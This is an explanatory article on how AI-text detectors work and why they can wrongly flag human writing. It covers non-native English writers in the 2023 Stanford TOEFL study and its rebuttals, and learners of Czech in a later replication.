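# Whose writing is mistaken for a machine's: human-likeness judgments across cultures and dialects

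## How people and software judge whether a text is human

A human-likeness judgment is a decision or rating about whether a text seems to come from a human writer. Teachers make such judgments about essays, editors about submissions, and moderators about product reviews. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, many of them have turned to AI detectors, programs that score how likely a text is to be machine-written. Both people and detectors judge a text against a limited sample of human writing. A teacher in Ohio has the essays she has marked over the years, while a detector depends on the texts its makers collected when they built it and chose its settings. The people whose writing serves as the standard are the judge's reference group. A writer outside that group may have their work judged machine-written even if they have never used a chatbot.

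Scholars who attribute disputed texts to authors faced a version of this problem long before chatbots. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (Mikros, 2025) describes one of their standard measures, which takes the most frequent words in a text and expresses how often each occurs as a distance from the average in a collection of texts. An author's style is then a pattern of departures from those averages, so it depends on the collection used. Pangram, a company that sells a detector, also describes AI detection as author identification, with the language model as one more author. This framing is awkward because the other candidate is every human writer.

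Researchers have studied three kinds of judge: detectors, ordinary readers, and the interrogators in a Turing test. In that test, which Alan Turing proposed in 1950, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine without seeing either, then says which one is the person. Interrogators have picked some recent language models as the person often enough for the models to pass. Readers and interrogators can seldom state the standard they apply, so experimenters infer it from their ratings and mistakes. Researchers can inspect more of a detector's standard, because somebody had to put it into a formula or a set of training texts.

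### What detectors measure

A language model takes in text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The simplest detectors use these probabilities directly. When a model generates text it mostly picks tokens it rates as probable, so its output tends to look predictable to a language model, while people choose more surprising words. The usual summary is the entropy of the text, the average negative log-likelihood per token:

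entropy = −(1/N) × Σ log P(token i | all earlier tokens)

Here N is the number of tokens. Perplexity is e raised to the entropy, so the two always rank texts in the same order, as Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický (2026) note in *Different Time, Different Language*, a study of detectors in Czech. The following example uses invented probabilities to compare two versions of a four-token sentence, one with a common last word and one with a rarer one.

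| Token | Probability | −log | Token | Probability | −log |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0.20 | 1.61 | The | 0.20 | 1.61 |
| tea | 0.02 | 3.91 | tea | 0.02 | 3.91 |
| was | 0.40 | 0.92 | was | 0.40 | 0.92 |
| cold | 0.10 | 2.30 | tepid | 0.001 | 6.91 |
| **Entropy** | | **2.19** | **Entropy** | | **3.34** |
| **Perplexity** | | **8.9** | **Perplexity** | | **28.1** |

In this example, one word triples the perplexity. A single "tepid" would barely change the perplexity of a five-hundred-token essay, but consistently choosing common words lowers the perplexity of the whole text, which this type of detector treats as a sign of machine writing. Related methods use ranks, meaning how far down the model's list of likely next tokens each actual token appears. According to the research group Epoch AI, the commercial detector GPTZero relies on perplexity and "burstiness", the amount by which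 the surprise varies across a text.

Detectors that rely on raw perplexity can mistake machine text for human writing when the prompt is unusual. *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars* (Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2024) calls this the capybara problem. If someone asks a chatbot for a few sentences about a capybara that is an astrophysicist, the answer will have high perplexity under any model that has not seen the request, so it passes as human on perplexity alone. A second family of detectors therefore measures how surprising a text is relative to a baseline.

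DetectGPT, which Mitchell, Lee and colleagues introduced in *DetectGPT* (2023), makes the comparison with altered copies of the same text:

1. A second model blanks out two-word stretches, up to about 15% of the words, and fills the gaps with plausible substitutes. It repeats this to produce as many as 100 variants.
2. The language model under suspicion assigns a log probability to the original and to each variant.
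3. The program subtracts the variants' average from the original's value, adjusts for how much the variants scatter, and calls the text machine-written if the result exceeds a threshold.

DetectGPT is based on the idea that a model's own output is near a local peak of probability, so almost any change makes it less likely, while changes to human prose can make it more or less likely. On fake news articles from a 20-billion-parameter model, DetectGPT scored a random machine text higher than a random human one 95% of the time, compared with 81% for the best earlier method of this kind.

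Binoculars, the detector of Hans and colleagues, scores a text without altering it, using two closely related models. It divides the text's log-perplexity under one model by a measure of how surprising the other model's next-token predictions are under the first. A low ratio means that the words are about as surprising as a machine's would have been. The capybara passage scored 0.73, well below the threshold of 0.901, and was classified as machine text. The US Constitution was too, at 0.76, because language models have practically memorised it. Binoculars correctly classified 99.67% of essays from a web forum for learners of English, and the same share of grammar-corrected versions. The developers ran this test themselves, but the result is a reason not to assume that every detector using token probabilities misjudges learners' writing.

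Classifiers make up the third family. Their makers collect texts labelled as human or machine and train a neural network to tell the two apart, without specifying what it should look for. In *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier*, Emi and Spero (2024) describe how their company trained an early version of its product. They gathered about 28 million human documents from 2021 or earlier. For each document used in training, a language model wrote a "mirror", a text on the same topic and of the same length, so that the network could not simply learn which subjects were more common in machine text. After a first round of training, they searched the large human pool for documents the network wrongly labelled as machine-written, generated mirrors for those too, and trained again. Repeating this cut the share of held-out human texts that the network mislabelled from 2.29%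 to 0.02%.

The pool, the closest thing to a reference group in numbers, held 15 million business and product reviews, 7 million books, 165,000 texts by learners of English and 23,000 pieces of student writing. Reviews outnumbered student work by about 650 to one. Emi and Spero credit the composition of the training set for the fact that the classifier flagged none of 91 essays by non-native writers. If they are right, how a classifier treats a group of writers depends a good deal on whether anyone collected that group's writing. The developers' figures give no assurance about dialects that nobody collected.

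### Errors and thresholds

The false positive rate is the share of human-written texts that a judge labels as machine-written, and the false negative rate is the share of machine-written texts that a judge labels as human. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) treats these two rates as the key statistics for choosing a detector. Epoch AI measured both for the June 2026 versions of three commercial detectors. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of 495 human passages, and Originality.ai flagged 4%. All three caught nearly everything that AI models wrote from a plain prompt, but they missed 10% to 18% of passages in which a model imitated a particular author. The human passages came from 99 well-known bloggers, fiction writers and scientists, so few students would see the sample as representative of them.

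Most detectors give a text a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which it counts as machine-written. Raising the threshold clears more human writers but also lets more machine text through. *Who Writes What* (2025) reports that GLTR, a detector that uses token ranks, had a false positive rate of 99.3% on one collection of human texts with the threshold at 0.5, 21.0% at 0.75 and 0.05% at 0.95. In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) ran 13 detectors, from all three families, on manuscripts that non-native writers had produced before ChatGPT, and found false positive rates from 0% to 100%. They used a threshold of 0.5 for every detector and acknowledge that other thresholds would give other rates, so some of that spread comes from the choice of threshold.

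Sellers of detectors make this choice on the customer's behalf. Pangram adjusts its scores to favour avoiding false positives, and in a later version it labels a text human up to 0.25 and AI from 0.75, with two grades of "AI-assisted" in between. No setting removes the trade-off. In tests on scientific abstracts, *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) found that moving Pangram's threshold from 0.4 to 0.5 raised the share of AI rewrites it missed from 10.5% to 13.5%, while the share of original abstracts it flagged stayed near 15%. (Those originals date from 2023 to 2025, so some of the 15% may be real AI use.)

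A careful tester first sets the false positive rate, which is the share of human texts wrongly flagged as machine-written. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) scores a set of human abstracts and places the threshold at the 99th percentile, so that exactly 1% of them are flagged. The same rate applies to other people's writing only if their scores are distributed in the same way.

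A simple detector flags every text whose entropy falls below a threshold, so it can flag one group of human writers more often than another if their average entropy is lower. Al Ali and colleagues report that essays by American eighth-graders averaged an entropy of 2.99, with a standard deviation of 0.44. Essays by Chinese learners of English, the ones that made detector bias famous in 2023, averaged 2.50, with a standard deviation of 0.39. If both distributions are normal, a threshold of 1.97 flags 1% of the American essays and about 9% of the learners' essays. Raising the threshold to 2.27 to catch more machine text flags 5% of the American essays and about 27% of the learners'. Someone who set the threshold by looking only at the American essays would have no way of noticing this difference.

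Garland (2026), in *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations*, turns this picture into an inequality that holds for any detector that sees only a single text:

false positive rate for a group ≥ share of machine text caught − distance between the group's writing and machine text

The distance here is the total variation distance, which runs from 0 for two identical sources to 1 for two that never overlap. It is defined as the largest difference any rule could produce between the shares of texts it flags from the two sources, so the inequality follows. For example, a detector that catches 80% of machine text must flag at least half the work of a group whose distance from machine text is 0.3. Better engineering cannot lower that minimum, but other evidence, such as drafts or earlier work by the same student, can help.

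The mathematics is sound, but how much it rules out depends on a distance between human and machine text that nobody has measured for any real group of students, as Garland concedes. For some writers the distance must be close to 1. In Epoch AI's test, Pangram flagged none of the human passages and caught all 297 that models wrote from a plain prompt, which could hardly happen if the two kinds of text overlapped much. The inequality therefore rules out almost nothing for the 99 authors in that test when their writing is compared with that kind of machine text. It would rule out more for people whose writing overlaps with a machine's.

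### Non-native writing, dialect and register

Being a non-native writer, using a dialect and choosing a register can each make a person's writing more or less like machine text, and discussions of detector bias often confuse the three. A non-native writer is someone writing in a language learned after their first. A dialect is a variety of a language shared by a region or community, with its own regular grammar and vocabulary, and most people who use one are native speakers. Register is the style of language suited to a situation, and everyone uses several. A solicitor from Leeds may say "it were freezing" at home and write "the premises were without heating" in a letter.

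Al Ali and colleagues found that learners' limited vocabulary lowers the entropy of their texts, while their errors raise it. When a correctly spelled word spans several tokens, the first token is often hard to predict and the rest are easy, but in a misspelt word the later tokens are improbable too. Whether vocabulary or errors have the larger effect depends on the language and the learner's level, so knowing that a writer is non-native is not enough to predict whether a score will rise or fall.

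If the toy sentence is changed to "The tea were cold", and the model gives "were" a probability of 0.004 where "was" had 0.40, the entropy is 3.34, the same as with "tepid". "Were" is a mistake if a learner writes it, but in parts of northern England it is the regular past tense. The formula cannot separate the two cases. But a dialect's rule recurs, so a model trained on enough of the dialect would give "were" a high probability, and the surprise would disappear. Whether such forms push a classifier toward "human" or "machine" has to be tested, because it depends on which training texts contained them and how those texts were labelled.

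Formal schooling, by contrast, tends to make writing look more like a machine's. Mikros cites research showing that the grammar of language models' output is more standardised than that of human texts, and schools also reward standard grammar. Register alone can have a very large effect. In the Czech data of Al Ali and colleagues, human texts from a general corpus of news, magazines and books averaged an entropy of 3.30, and GPT-4o's imitations of them averaged 2.14. Thesis abstracts from 2020 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed, averaged 2.34. If we again treat all three as bell curves, flagging every text below 2.7 would catch about 97% of the machine texts and only about 1% of the general human ones, but it would also wrongly flag roughly 84% of the abstracts.

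## The 2023 Stanford test on essays by Chinese learners of English

Detector bias became a public issue in the spring of 2023, when Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023) of Stanford University posted *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*. They ran two sets of human essays through seven detectors. One set was 91 essays for the Test of English as a Foreign Language (TOEFL), which many universities require foreign applicants to take. The researchers collected these from a Chinese educational forum, and all were written by 2020, before ChatGPT existed. The other set was 88 essays by American eighth-graders, aged 13 or 14, which the Hewlett Foundation had released for a competition in automated marking.

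In the preprint, the detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61.22% of the TOEFL essays and 5.19% of the essays by American eighth-graders. Each essay received seven verdicts, so 390 of the 637 verdicts on the TOEFL essays were wrong, as were 32 of the 616 on the American essays. The version in the journal *Patterns* gives averages of 61.3% and 5.1%.

All seven detectors flagged the same 18 of the 91 TOEFL essays, and at least one detector flagged 89. The figure of 89 matters mainly to a student whose teacher keeps trying detectors until one flags the essay. The agreement on 18 is better evidence about the cause. If the detectors had erred independently, at an average rate of 61%, all seven would be expected to flag about three of the same essays at most (0.6122⁷ × 91 ≈ 2.9). The higher number suggests that they were all responding to the same property of the text, so a second detector's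 result added less information than a teacher might suppose.

That property was probably low perplexity. Liang and colleagues measured it with GPT-2 XL, an older open model, and found that the 18 essays had clearly lower perplexity than the other 73 (p ≈ 0.0001). They attributed this to the smaller vocabulary of people writing in a second language. In *AI-Detectors Biased Against Non-Native English Writers* (2023), an article from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, the study's senior author, James Zou, said that perplexity correlates with the sophistication of the writing. That overstates the link, since a rare word raises perplexity whether or not it fits.

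### Changing the words and keeping the essay

The 18 essays that all seven detectors flagged had lower perplexity, but this is only a correlation, and the two groups of writers differed in age, schooling and task as well as first language. Liang and colleagues therefore had ChatGPT change the essays' vocabulary and ran the detectors again. When it made the vocabulary of the TOEFL essays more like a native speaker's, the average false positive rate fell from 61.22% to 11.77%, the number that all seven detectors flagged fell from 18 to one, and perplexity rose. When it simplified the words in the American essays to resemble a non-native speaker's, the rate rose from 5.19% to 56.65% and perplexity fell.

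The author, topic and most of the argument of each essay stayed the same, so the rewriting must have caused the change in the verdicts. This is the study's best evidence that limited vocabulary causes false positives, and that being Chinese, an adult or a TOEFL candidate does not matter in itself.

ChatGPT did the rewriting, and Emi (2025), in *How accurate is Pangram AI Detection on ESL?*, counts it as a flaw that Liang and colleagues still treated the rewritten essays as human. The objection is reasonable for the American essays, because a detector that flags an essay reworded by ChatGPT may be right, and nobody can tell how much of the rise to 56.65% is correct detection. For the TOEFL essays, ChatGPT's role strengthens the result, because the detectors flagged fewer essays after the rewriting made them more machine-made. ChatGPT may also have corrected some grammar, but Al Ali and colleagues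 showed that corrections make a text more predictable, which would have tended to increase the number flagged. In a cleaner experiment, people would have simplified the American essays.

Liang and colleagues also looked for the same pattern in professional writing. They tested the abstracts of 1,574 papers accepted by ICLR, a machine learning conference whose 2023 submission deadline fell two months before ChatGPT's release. Abstracts by authors based in countries where English is not the native language had lower perplexity (p = 0.035), and the difference remained after adjusting for the papers' review scores. This is weak support, partly because the test was one-sided. A two-sided test would have given a p-value of about 0.07. With so many papers, a p-value near the usual cut-off of 0.05 also means that the difference is small. In addition, an author's country is only a rough guide to their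 first language.

### How far the result reaches

Liang and colleagues call their work a pilot study and name its small samples as a limitation, but the samples are large enough to show that the gap was real. With 91 essays, the 61% could be off by about ten percentage points in either direction by chance, and with 88 essays, the 5% could be off by about five. Even if both errors narrowed the gap, it would still be about 40 points. It is less clear which writers the 91 essays represent.

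The essays presumably all come from speakers of one language, or of closely related ones, and the effect of learning English from Chinese may differ from the effect of learning it from Spanish or Yoruba. The result also does not hold for every language that people learn. Al Ali and colleagues found higher entropy in essays by learners of Czech than in those by native pupils. It is also unclear how the essays came to be written. Times Higher Education's *AI text detectors 'biased against non-native English speakers'* (2023) reported that students had written them as part of their TOEFL exams, but Liang and colleagues say only that they found them on a forum, and Turnitin, which sells a detector to universities, calls them practice essays. People who post on a test-preparation forum may rely on memorised phrases, or may post versions edited by a tutor. Either would make the essays more predictable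 than what the same people write in a seminar.

The American essays were written by eighth-graders, who make more spelling mistakes and wander off the point more often than adults who have prepared for an exam. Some of the gap between the groups could therefore be due to age. Liang and colleagues partly address this with a third set, 70 American college application essays, for which they report a false positive rate near zero. The applicants were closer in age to the TOEFL candidates, but their essays came from websites that display successful examples, and a polished personal story is very different from a timed argument on a set question.

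Simon Couch also warns in *Package 'detectors'*, a public release of the detectors' scores, that some of the writers labeled as native may not be. If so, the true gap between the two groups was probably a little wider than the measured one. In the same data, any score above 0.5 counts as "AI", so a higher threshold would have cleared some learners.

The entropy figures help test the vocabulary explanation. Liang and colleagues warned that most of their detectors were built on GPT-2, and that a newer model might behave differently. Al Ali and colleagues' figures come from Llama 3.2, a 2024 model, and the learners' essays are still more predictable than the American ones. But the threshold that flags 5% of the American essays flags only about 27% of the learners' essays, compared with 61% for the seven detectors. Predictable wording, at least as measured with Llama, seems to explain less than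 half of the gap. GPT-2 may have exaggerated the difference in predictability, and the detectors probably also responded to other features, possibly including the essays' length.

### Short texts and Turnitin's reply

The TOEFL essays are very short, with a median length of 104 words according to *Ghostbuster* (2023), which introduced a detector of the same name. A larger collection of TOEFL essays has a median of 315. Entropy is an average, so it varies more when calculated over fewer words. For the same writer, scores on 104-word texts should vary about 1.7 times as much as scores on 315-word texts, so more of them will fall on the wrong side of any threshold.

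In the *Ghostbuster* tests, detectors that were more than 95% accurate on learners' writing in general did much worse on these 91 essays. Ghostbuster's F1, a score out of 100 that falls with both missed machine texts and false alarms, was 74.7 on the essays, compared with 75.6 to 93.1 on other unfamiliar texts of about 100 words. *Ghostbuster* attributes the drop largely, though not entirely, to length. That seems fair, since 74.7 is just below the range for other texts of that length. But length cannot explain the rewriting experiment unless ChatGPT also made the essays much longer. The essays' shortness probably made the detectors' scores unstable, and their plain vocabulary pushed the scores towards "machine".

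Turnitin's main defence was that the essays were too short for its detector, which was not among the seven tested. The company first responded in The Markup's *AI Detection Tools Falsely Accuse International Students of Cheating* (2023), saying that it had trained the detector on writing by multilingual students and by English speakers in several countries, so the detector should not have the bias. A proper test followed in October 2023. In *Turnitin's AI detector shows no statistically significant bias against English Language Learners*, David Adamson points out that all 91 essays were under 150 words, while Turnitin does not score anything under 300. It had set that minimum after finding too many false positives in shorter submissions.

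Adamson took essays by native speakers and learners from three public collections and split each group by length, into texts of 150 to 300 words and texts of 300 words or more, with up to 2,000 texts in each of the four sets. According to rates Emi later quoted, the detector flagged 1.4% of the learners' longer texts and 1.3% of the native speakers'. The difference was not statistically significant. In the shorter texts, the gap was larger, and the false positive rates were significantly above the company's target of 1%.

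With 2,000 essays in a group, a measured difference of 0.1 points is consistent with a true gap of up to about 0.8 points, far below the 56 points in the Stanford test. The reply is therefore good for the texts that Turnitin actually scores, if one trusts a seller's test of its own product. It also supports part of the finding it was meant to rebut, because learners did fare worse than native speakers when the texts were short. The 300-word minimum steadies the scores, but it also removes many of the learners with the smallest vocabularies, because those who reach 300 words in a timed task are mostly the more fluent ones. Adamson adds that most of the learners' texts were short persuasive or informative tasks, and that there was no comparable public collection of full-length university essays, which are the texts universities use the detector on.

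At the end of 2023, these two tests were nearly all the evidence available. Ardito (2023), in *Contra generative AI detection in higher education assessments*, knew of no others and concluded that they did not yet establish a bias. He was a mathematics lecturer at Manchester who wanted universities to give up detectors altogether, so he had good reason to welcome the Stanford result.

### Detectors trained on learners' essays

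A larger study, *Detecting ChatGPT-Generated Essays in a Large-Scale Writing Assessment* by Yang Jiang and three colleagues, came from ETS in 2024. ETS runs the TOEFL and the GRE, an admissions test for graduate schools. The team trained its own detectors to distinguish GRE candidates' essays from ChatGPT's, rather than testing detectors already on the market. According to Emi, the study covered about 2,000 essays by non-native speakers, and the detectors used hand-picked features of the text, including perplexity. Jiang reports an accuracy close to 100%, and the team found no bias against non-native speakers.

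These detectors included perplexity among their features, so they should have shown the bias too if low perplexity alone were enough to get learners' writing flagged as machine-generated. An example with invented averages shows how training data can affect whether a detector has this bias.

| Writer | Entropy | Errors per 100 words |
|---|---|---|
| American pupil | 3.0 | 3 |
| Learner of English | 2.5 | 4 |
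| Chatbot | 2.2 | 0 |

Suppose a developer has essays only from the American pupils and the chatbot. An entropy threshold of 2.6, halfway between the two, separates them well, but it also flags the average learner. If the developer adds learners' essays, labelled as human, the old threshold misclassifies many of them. Training then lowers the threshold or gives more weight to the number of errors in an essay, which separates both groups of people from the chatbot. A careful learner who makes few errors and uses plain words would still be at risk of being flagged, because that person's writing is close to the chatbot's on both measures.

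Commercial developers describe similar remedies. Emi attributes Pangram's results partly to training on informal text from social media and on English from websites with foreign domains, much of it presumably written by non-native speakers. Pangram also had language models generate training texts in the style of a non-native writer. The training data then includes learner-like English labeled as human and as machine, so the network cannot use the style itself as a sign of either.

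Jiang's co-author Jiangang Hao (2026), in *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment*, uses the GRE result to argue against banning detectors. He says that the calls for a ban grew out of a small dataset and that carefully developed detectors need not be biased. Emi finds the GRE experiment simplified and contrived, and objects that it left out the commercial detectors people use. As a founder of Pangram he has a stake in this, but the point is correct. Liang and colleagues showed that seven products available in March 2023 misjudged a particular set of learners. Jiang's team showed that detection does not have to work that way, but a teacher in 2023 had access only to the products.

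The GRE detectors also had advantages that a teacher cannot reproduce. ETS knows the questions in advance, supervises the writing, and holds large numbers of authentic answers from people with many first languages. Hao accepts that a detector becomes less reliable as conditions differ more from those in its training. In his own experiments, detectors trained on essays from GPT-4 and closely related models generally performed poorly on essays from GPT-5. A detector trained on essays from all the models together did better.

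### The same essays on later versions

At least two of the seven products, GPTZero and Originality.ai, are still on the market, and Epoch AI tested the June 2026 versions of both. The education groups Quill.org and CommonLit closed their detector, AI Writing Check, in the summer of 2023, saying that generative AI had become too sophisticated to detect. Liang and colleagues also used a detector made for OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2. People often confuse it with a newer one that OpenAI withdrew for low accuracy at about the time AI Writing Check closed. The other three were Sapling, Crossplag and ZeroGPT, and nobody seems to have published a rerun of the essays on their newer versions.

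Liang's dissertation, *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025), reprints the 2023 figures. Companies have done the reruns. GPTZero tested its version 5.0 on the 91 essays in November 2026, and Pangram, which was not in the original test, has run them at least twice. *The Algorithm Grading Your Words*, a student's analysis of the released scores, is the source for the first row below. It gives original false-positive rates of 51.6% for GPTZero and 75.8% for Originality.ai.

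| Detector | Date of test | Who ran it | TOEFL essays flagged, out of 91 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPTZero | March 2023 | Liang and colleagues | 47 |
| GPTZero | October 2023 | GPTZero | 7, or 1 if "possible AI" counts as human |
| Pangram | July 2024 | Emi and Spero | 0 |
| Pangram | April 2025 | Emi | 0 |
| GPTZero 5.0 | November 2026 | GPTZero | 0 |

GPTZero 5.0 also cleared all 88 American essays. A score of zero on 91 essays is imprecise, since a detector that wrongly flags 3% of such essays on average would still flag none of the 91 about one time in sixteen. Detectors may also have been trained on these essays, which Liang and colleagues put online in 2023 and which every detector company knows. Emi states that Pangram kept them out of its training data. GPTZero gives that assurance for a collection of American school essays, but not for these 91.

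Tests on larger collections strengthen the evidence of improvement. Emi reports that Pangram flagged 8 of 25,021 learners' texts. GPTZero reports no false positives on 914 school essays by English language learners or on 13,461 other texts by non-native writers, all of at least 300 words. The companies ran these tests too. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026), an independent study, found very low false positive rates for both detectors on application essays from before ChatGPT. The rates rose when the researchers also counted verdicts of "mixed" authorship as AI use, and GPTZero's rose about tenfold when they also lowered the required confidence. The study covered applicants in general, so it supports the companies' claims about overall accuracy more than their claims about learners.

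Other results are less reassuring. *Identifying Bias in Machine-generated Text Detection*, an audit of 16 systems, found that learners' essays were more likely to be labeled machine-written. *The impact of generative artificial intelligence tools on assessment equity*, a systematic review on medical students, pooled six experiments and found median false positive rates of 55.7% for non-native speakers and 3.2% for native speakers, close to the Stanford result. These rates depend heavily on which detectors and versions the experiments used. The 2023 study still influences British arguments about misconduct cases, as in *Catching the wrong students* (2026) by HEPI, a higher education think tank. Its 61% figure is an average over seven programs as they stood in March 2023, so it is weak evidence about GPTZero 5.0. The newer products still lack an independent test on short learner essays that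 their makers have never seen.

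## The same test in Czech

The Stanford study used essays by learners of English and detectors from early 2023. Al Ali and colleagues ran a similar test on Czech with detectors from 2025, and presented it at a student workshop in Rabat in March 2026. Because both the language and the detectors had changed, either could explain a different result. To help separate the two effects, they also ran some of their detectors on the original English essays.

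Their main comparison used 450 essays by learners of Czech and 450 by native schoolchildren. The researchers included only learners who had studied the language for at least two years, to exclude texts with too many mistakes. They matched each learner's essay with the native essay closest in file size, from a collection covering the fifth grade through secondary school. The average essay had more than 330 words and punctuation marks combined, roughly three times the length of a typical TOEFL essay. A second comparison used 29 essays by advanced learners and 29 by native pupils aged 16 to 18.

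The team measured entropy with a small version of Llama 3.2 because GPT-2, which was used for the Stanford measurements, handles Czech poorly. They skipped the first 50 tokens of each text, where the model has little context, and stopped at token 512. The learners' essays averaged 3.48 and the native pupils' 3.19, so the learners' writing was less predictable (p < 10⁻¹⁴). On the English essays, the same model gave learners a lower average than native writers, 2.50 against 2.99, so the change of model does not explain the reversal.

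The gap is also smaller in Czech than in English. If the distributions are normal, a random learner's essay in Czech has higher entropy than a random native pupil's about 65% of the time. In the English data, the learner's essay has lower entropy about 80% of the time.

### Errors against vocabulary

Al Ali and colleagues attribute the reversal to the balance between learners' limited vocabulary, which lowers entropy, and their mistakes, which raise it. Czech offers many more chances to make mistakes than English does, because its nouns change their endings across seven cases and adjectives have to match. For example, "with a friend" is *s kamarádem*, and a learner who leaves the noun in its dictionary form, *kamarád*, has made a mistake that isn't possible in English.

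We can roughly estimate how many mistakes this explanation requires. If a wrong ending makes one token a hundred times less probable, it adds ln 100, or 4.6, to that token's surprise, and so 0.046 to the average over a hundred tokens. Suppose a limited vocabulary lowers entropy in Czech by 0.49, the gap between the two English groups. Learners would then need about 11 more such tokens per hundred than native pupils to match their entropy, and about 17 more to exceed it by 0.29. One misspelt word can disturb two or three tokens, so six to nine extra mistakes per hundred tokens might be enough.

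A study of Swedish learner essays provides independent evidence for the effect of errors. In *Harnessing GPT to Study Second Language Learner Essays*, Muñoz Sánchez, Dobnik and Volodina (2024) used a language model built for the Nordic languages to measure the entropy of essays graded on the European scale of language ability, which runs from A1 for beginners to C2. Mean entropy fell at every step, from 5.25 at A1 to 3.67 at C1, the second-highest level. Correction also lowered the entropy of all 502 essays that came with corrected versions.

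| Course level | Essays | Original | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 289 | 4.13 | 3.05 |
| Intermediate | 45 | 4.28 | 3.11 |
| Advanced | 168 | 3.59 | 3.10 |

After correction, the three levels are almost equally predictable, with a difference of only 0.05 between the beginners' essays and the advanced ones. If beginners' smaller vocabulary had a strong effect, their corrected essays would be clearly more predictable. In these essays, mistakes and other non-standard wording affect predictability far more than the range of words does.

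This supports the idea of two opposite effects but weakens the case that Czech grammar determines which is stronger. Swedish has much simpler word endings than Czech, yet errors still have the stronger effect. The learners' level may matter as much as the language. People who sit the TOEFL to get into a university probably make fewer mistakes than many people with two years of Czech. Muñoz Sánchez and colleagues had no essays by native speakers, so their data cannot show whether Swedish learners fall above or below natives. Settling the question would require comparing learners of equal ability in several languages, which nobody seems to have done.

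Corrections can affect a detector's verdict as well as a text's entropy. In *Amplifying, Not Learning*, Smirnov (2026) made minimal grammar corrections to English essays by non-native writers without changing the content. The detector's estimated probability that an essay was machine-written rose by 0.15 to 0.21, about three times as much as for native writing that was already fluent. A learner who runs a grammar checker before handing in an essay may therefore remove some of the features that made it look human.

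### One threshold in two languages

Suppose a detector flags every text with an entropy below 2.4. For the TOEFL essays, that threshold is (2.50 − 2.40) / 0.39 = 0.26 standard deviations below the published mean. If their entropies are normally distributed, the detector would flag about 40% of them. The last column of this table shows the results of the same calculation for the other groups.

| Essays | Mean entropy | Standard deviation | Share flagged |
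|---|---|---|---|
| English: TOEFL candidates | 2.50 | 0.39 | 40% |
| English: American eighth-graders | 2.99 | 0.44 | 9% |
| Czech: learners | 3.48 | 0.57 | 3% |
| Czech: native pupils | 3.19 | 0.49 | 5% |
| Czech: advanced learners | 2.97 | 0.36 | 6% |
| Czech: native pupils aged 16–18 | 2.85 | 0.22 | 2% |

No detector in use applies this rule, and the shares depend on the assumption that the distributions are normal. Under that assumption, a single threshold makes learners of English more than four times as likely as native pupils to be flagged as machines, while in Czech the main group of learners is slightly less likely to be flagged than native speakers.

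Entropy values in Czech and English are not quite comparable, however. *Morphology Matters* (2020) compared many languages and found that text in more inflected languages tends to have higher surprise under models that, like Llama, work with pieces of words. It is therefore fairer to set a separate threshold for each language. If we set the Czech threshold at 2.53, so that it also flags 9% of native pupils, it flags about 5% of the learners, still well below the 40% in English.

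It does not hold for the advanced group. Those learners have higher mean entropy than the older pupils, but their scores are also more spread out, so more of them have very low scores. A threshold that flags 9% of the older pupils would flag about 12% of the advanced learners. With 29 essays on each side, neither the means nor the spreads are precise enough to rely on, and the difference in means is not statistically significant (p > 0.19). Still, a group can have both higher average entropy and more false positives, and the Czech study mainly reports average entropy.

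### Three detectors on Czech essays

Al Ali and colleagues also tested three detectors. The first was a naive Bayes classifier, which ignores word order. It learns how often each word occurs in human and machine text, then adds up the evidence from the words in a new text. The second was RobeCzech, a neural language model for Czech, which the team trained further for this task. Both learned from human texts, mainly from newspapers and magazines, and GPT-4o's continuations of them. The third was Plagramme, a commercial product that handles several languages, which the team ran on at most 100 texts from each group. The table gives the false positive rates in per cent.

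| Detector | Learners | Native pupils | Advanced learners | Pupils aged 16–18 | Thesis abstracts, 2020–21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 8.7 | 6.2 | 24.1 | 24.1 | 80.2 |
| RobeCzech | 47.6 | 28.4 | 89.7 | 62.1 | 66.2 |
| RobeCzech with added noise | 32.6 | 37.7 | 75.9 | 66.2 | 35.0 |
| Plagramme | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 3.5 | 4.0 |

At first RobeCzech seemed strongly biased against learners. The researchers then noticed that the native pupils' essays contained non-breaking spaces, which keep two words on the same line and appeared in none of their other collections. When they replaced these with ordinary spaces, the false positive rate for native pupils rose from 28.4% to 57.6%, well above the learners' rate. The model had apparently learned to associate rare characters with human writing. After the researchers retrained it with random characters and spacing mixed into the texts,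 the difference between the two large groups shrank to five points, in the learners' favour.

Al Ali and colleagues conclude that none of the detectors had a systematic bias against learners of Czech. This fairly describes the table, but the evidence behind it is uneven. RobeCzech flags so many essays from all groups that its result is weak evidence about any detector people would want to use. The naive Bayes gap of 2.5 points could be chance. Plagramme is the realistic case, but its main comparison is two false positives against one. With 100 essays in each group, the test could easily miss a true gap of about four points.

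The advanced learners are the closest match in ability to the Stanford writers, but there are only 29 of them, so each essay changes the result by more than three percentage points. The study lists another Slavic language as the first language of 24 of them, including 17 Russian speakers, and lists no Chinese speakers. Russian speakers already know the roots of many Czech words, which should reduce the problem of a small vocabulary. The larger group of learners is more mixed and includes 70 Chinese speakers. Their results would have allowed a closer comparison with the TOEFL essays, but the study does not report them separately.

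Genre made a much larger difference than native status for the naive Bayes detector. It flagged 80.2% of the thesis abstracts from 2020 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed, compared with less than 10% of the essays in either large group. The human Czech in its training data was mostly journalism, and academic vocabulary was presumably closer to GPT-4o's. Smirnov found a similar problem in English, where a detector at its default threshold flagged 70% of formal essays by native-speaking students, and in Chinese, where formal prose also fared badly. Plagramme's 4% shows that a detector can avoid most of these errors.

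### Do the detectors rely on entropy?

Al Ali and colleagues tested whether low entropy was what got texts flagged by correlating entropy with each detector's scores, separately for human and machine texts. The average correlations were negative, as expected if predictable texts tended to score as more machine-like, but none was stronger than 0.2. A correlation of 0.2 accounts for only 4% of the variation in scores. The researchers take this as evidence that current detectors can work without depending much on perplexity.

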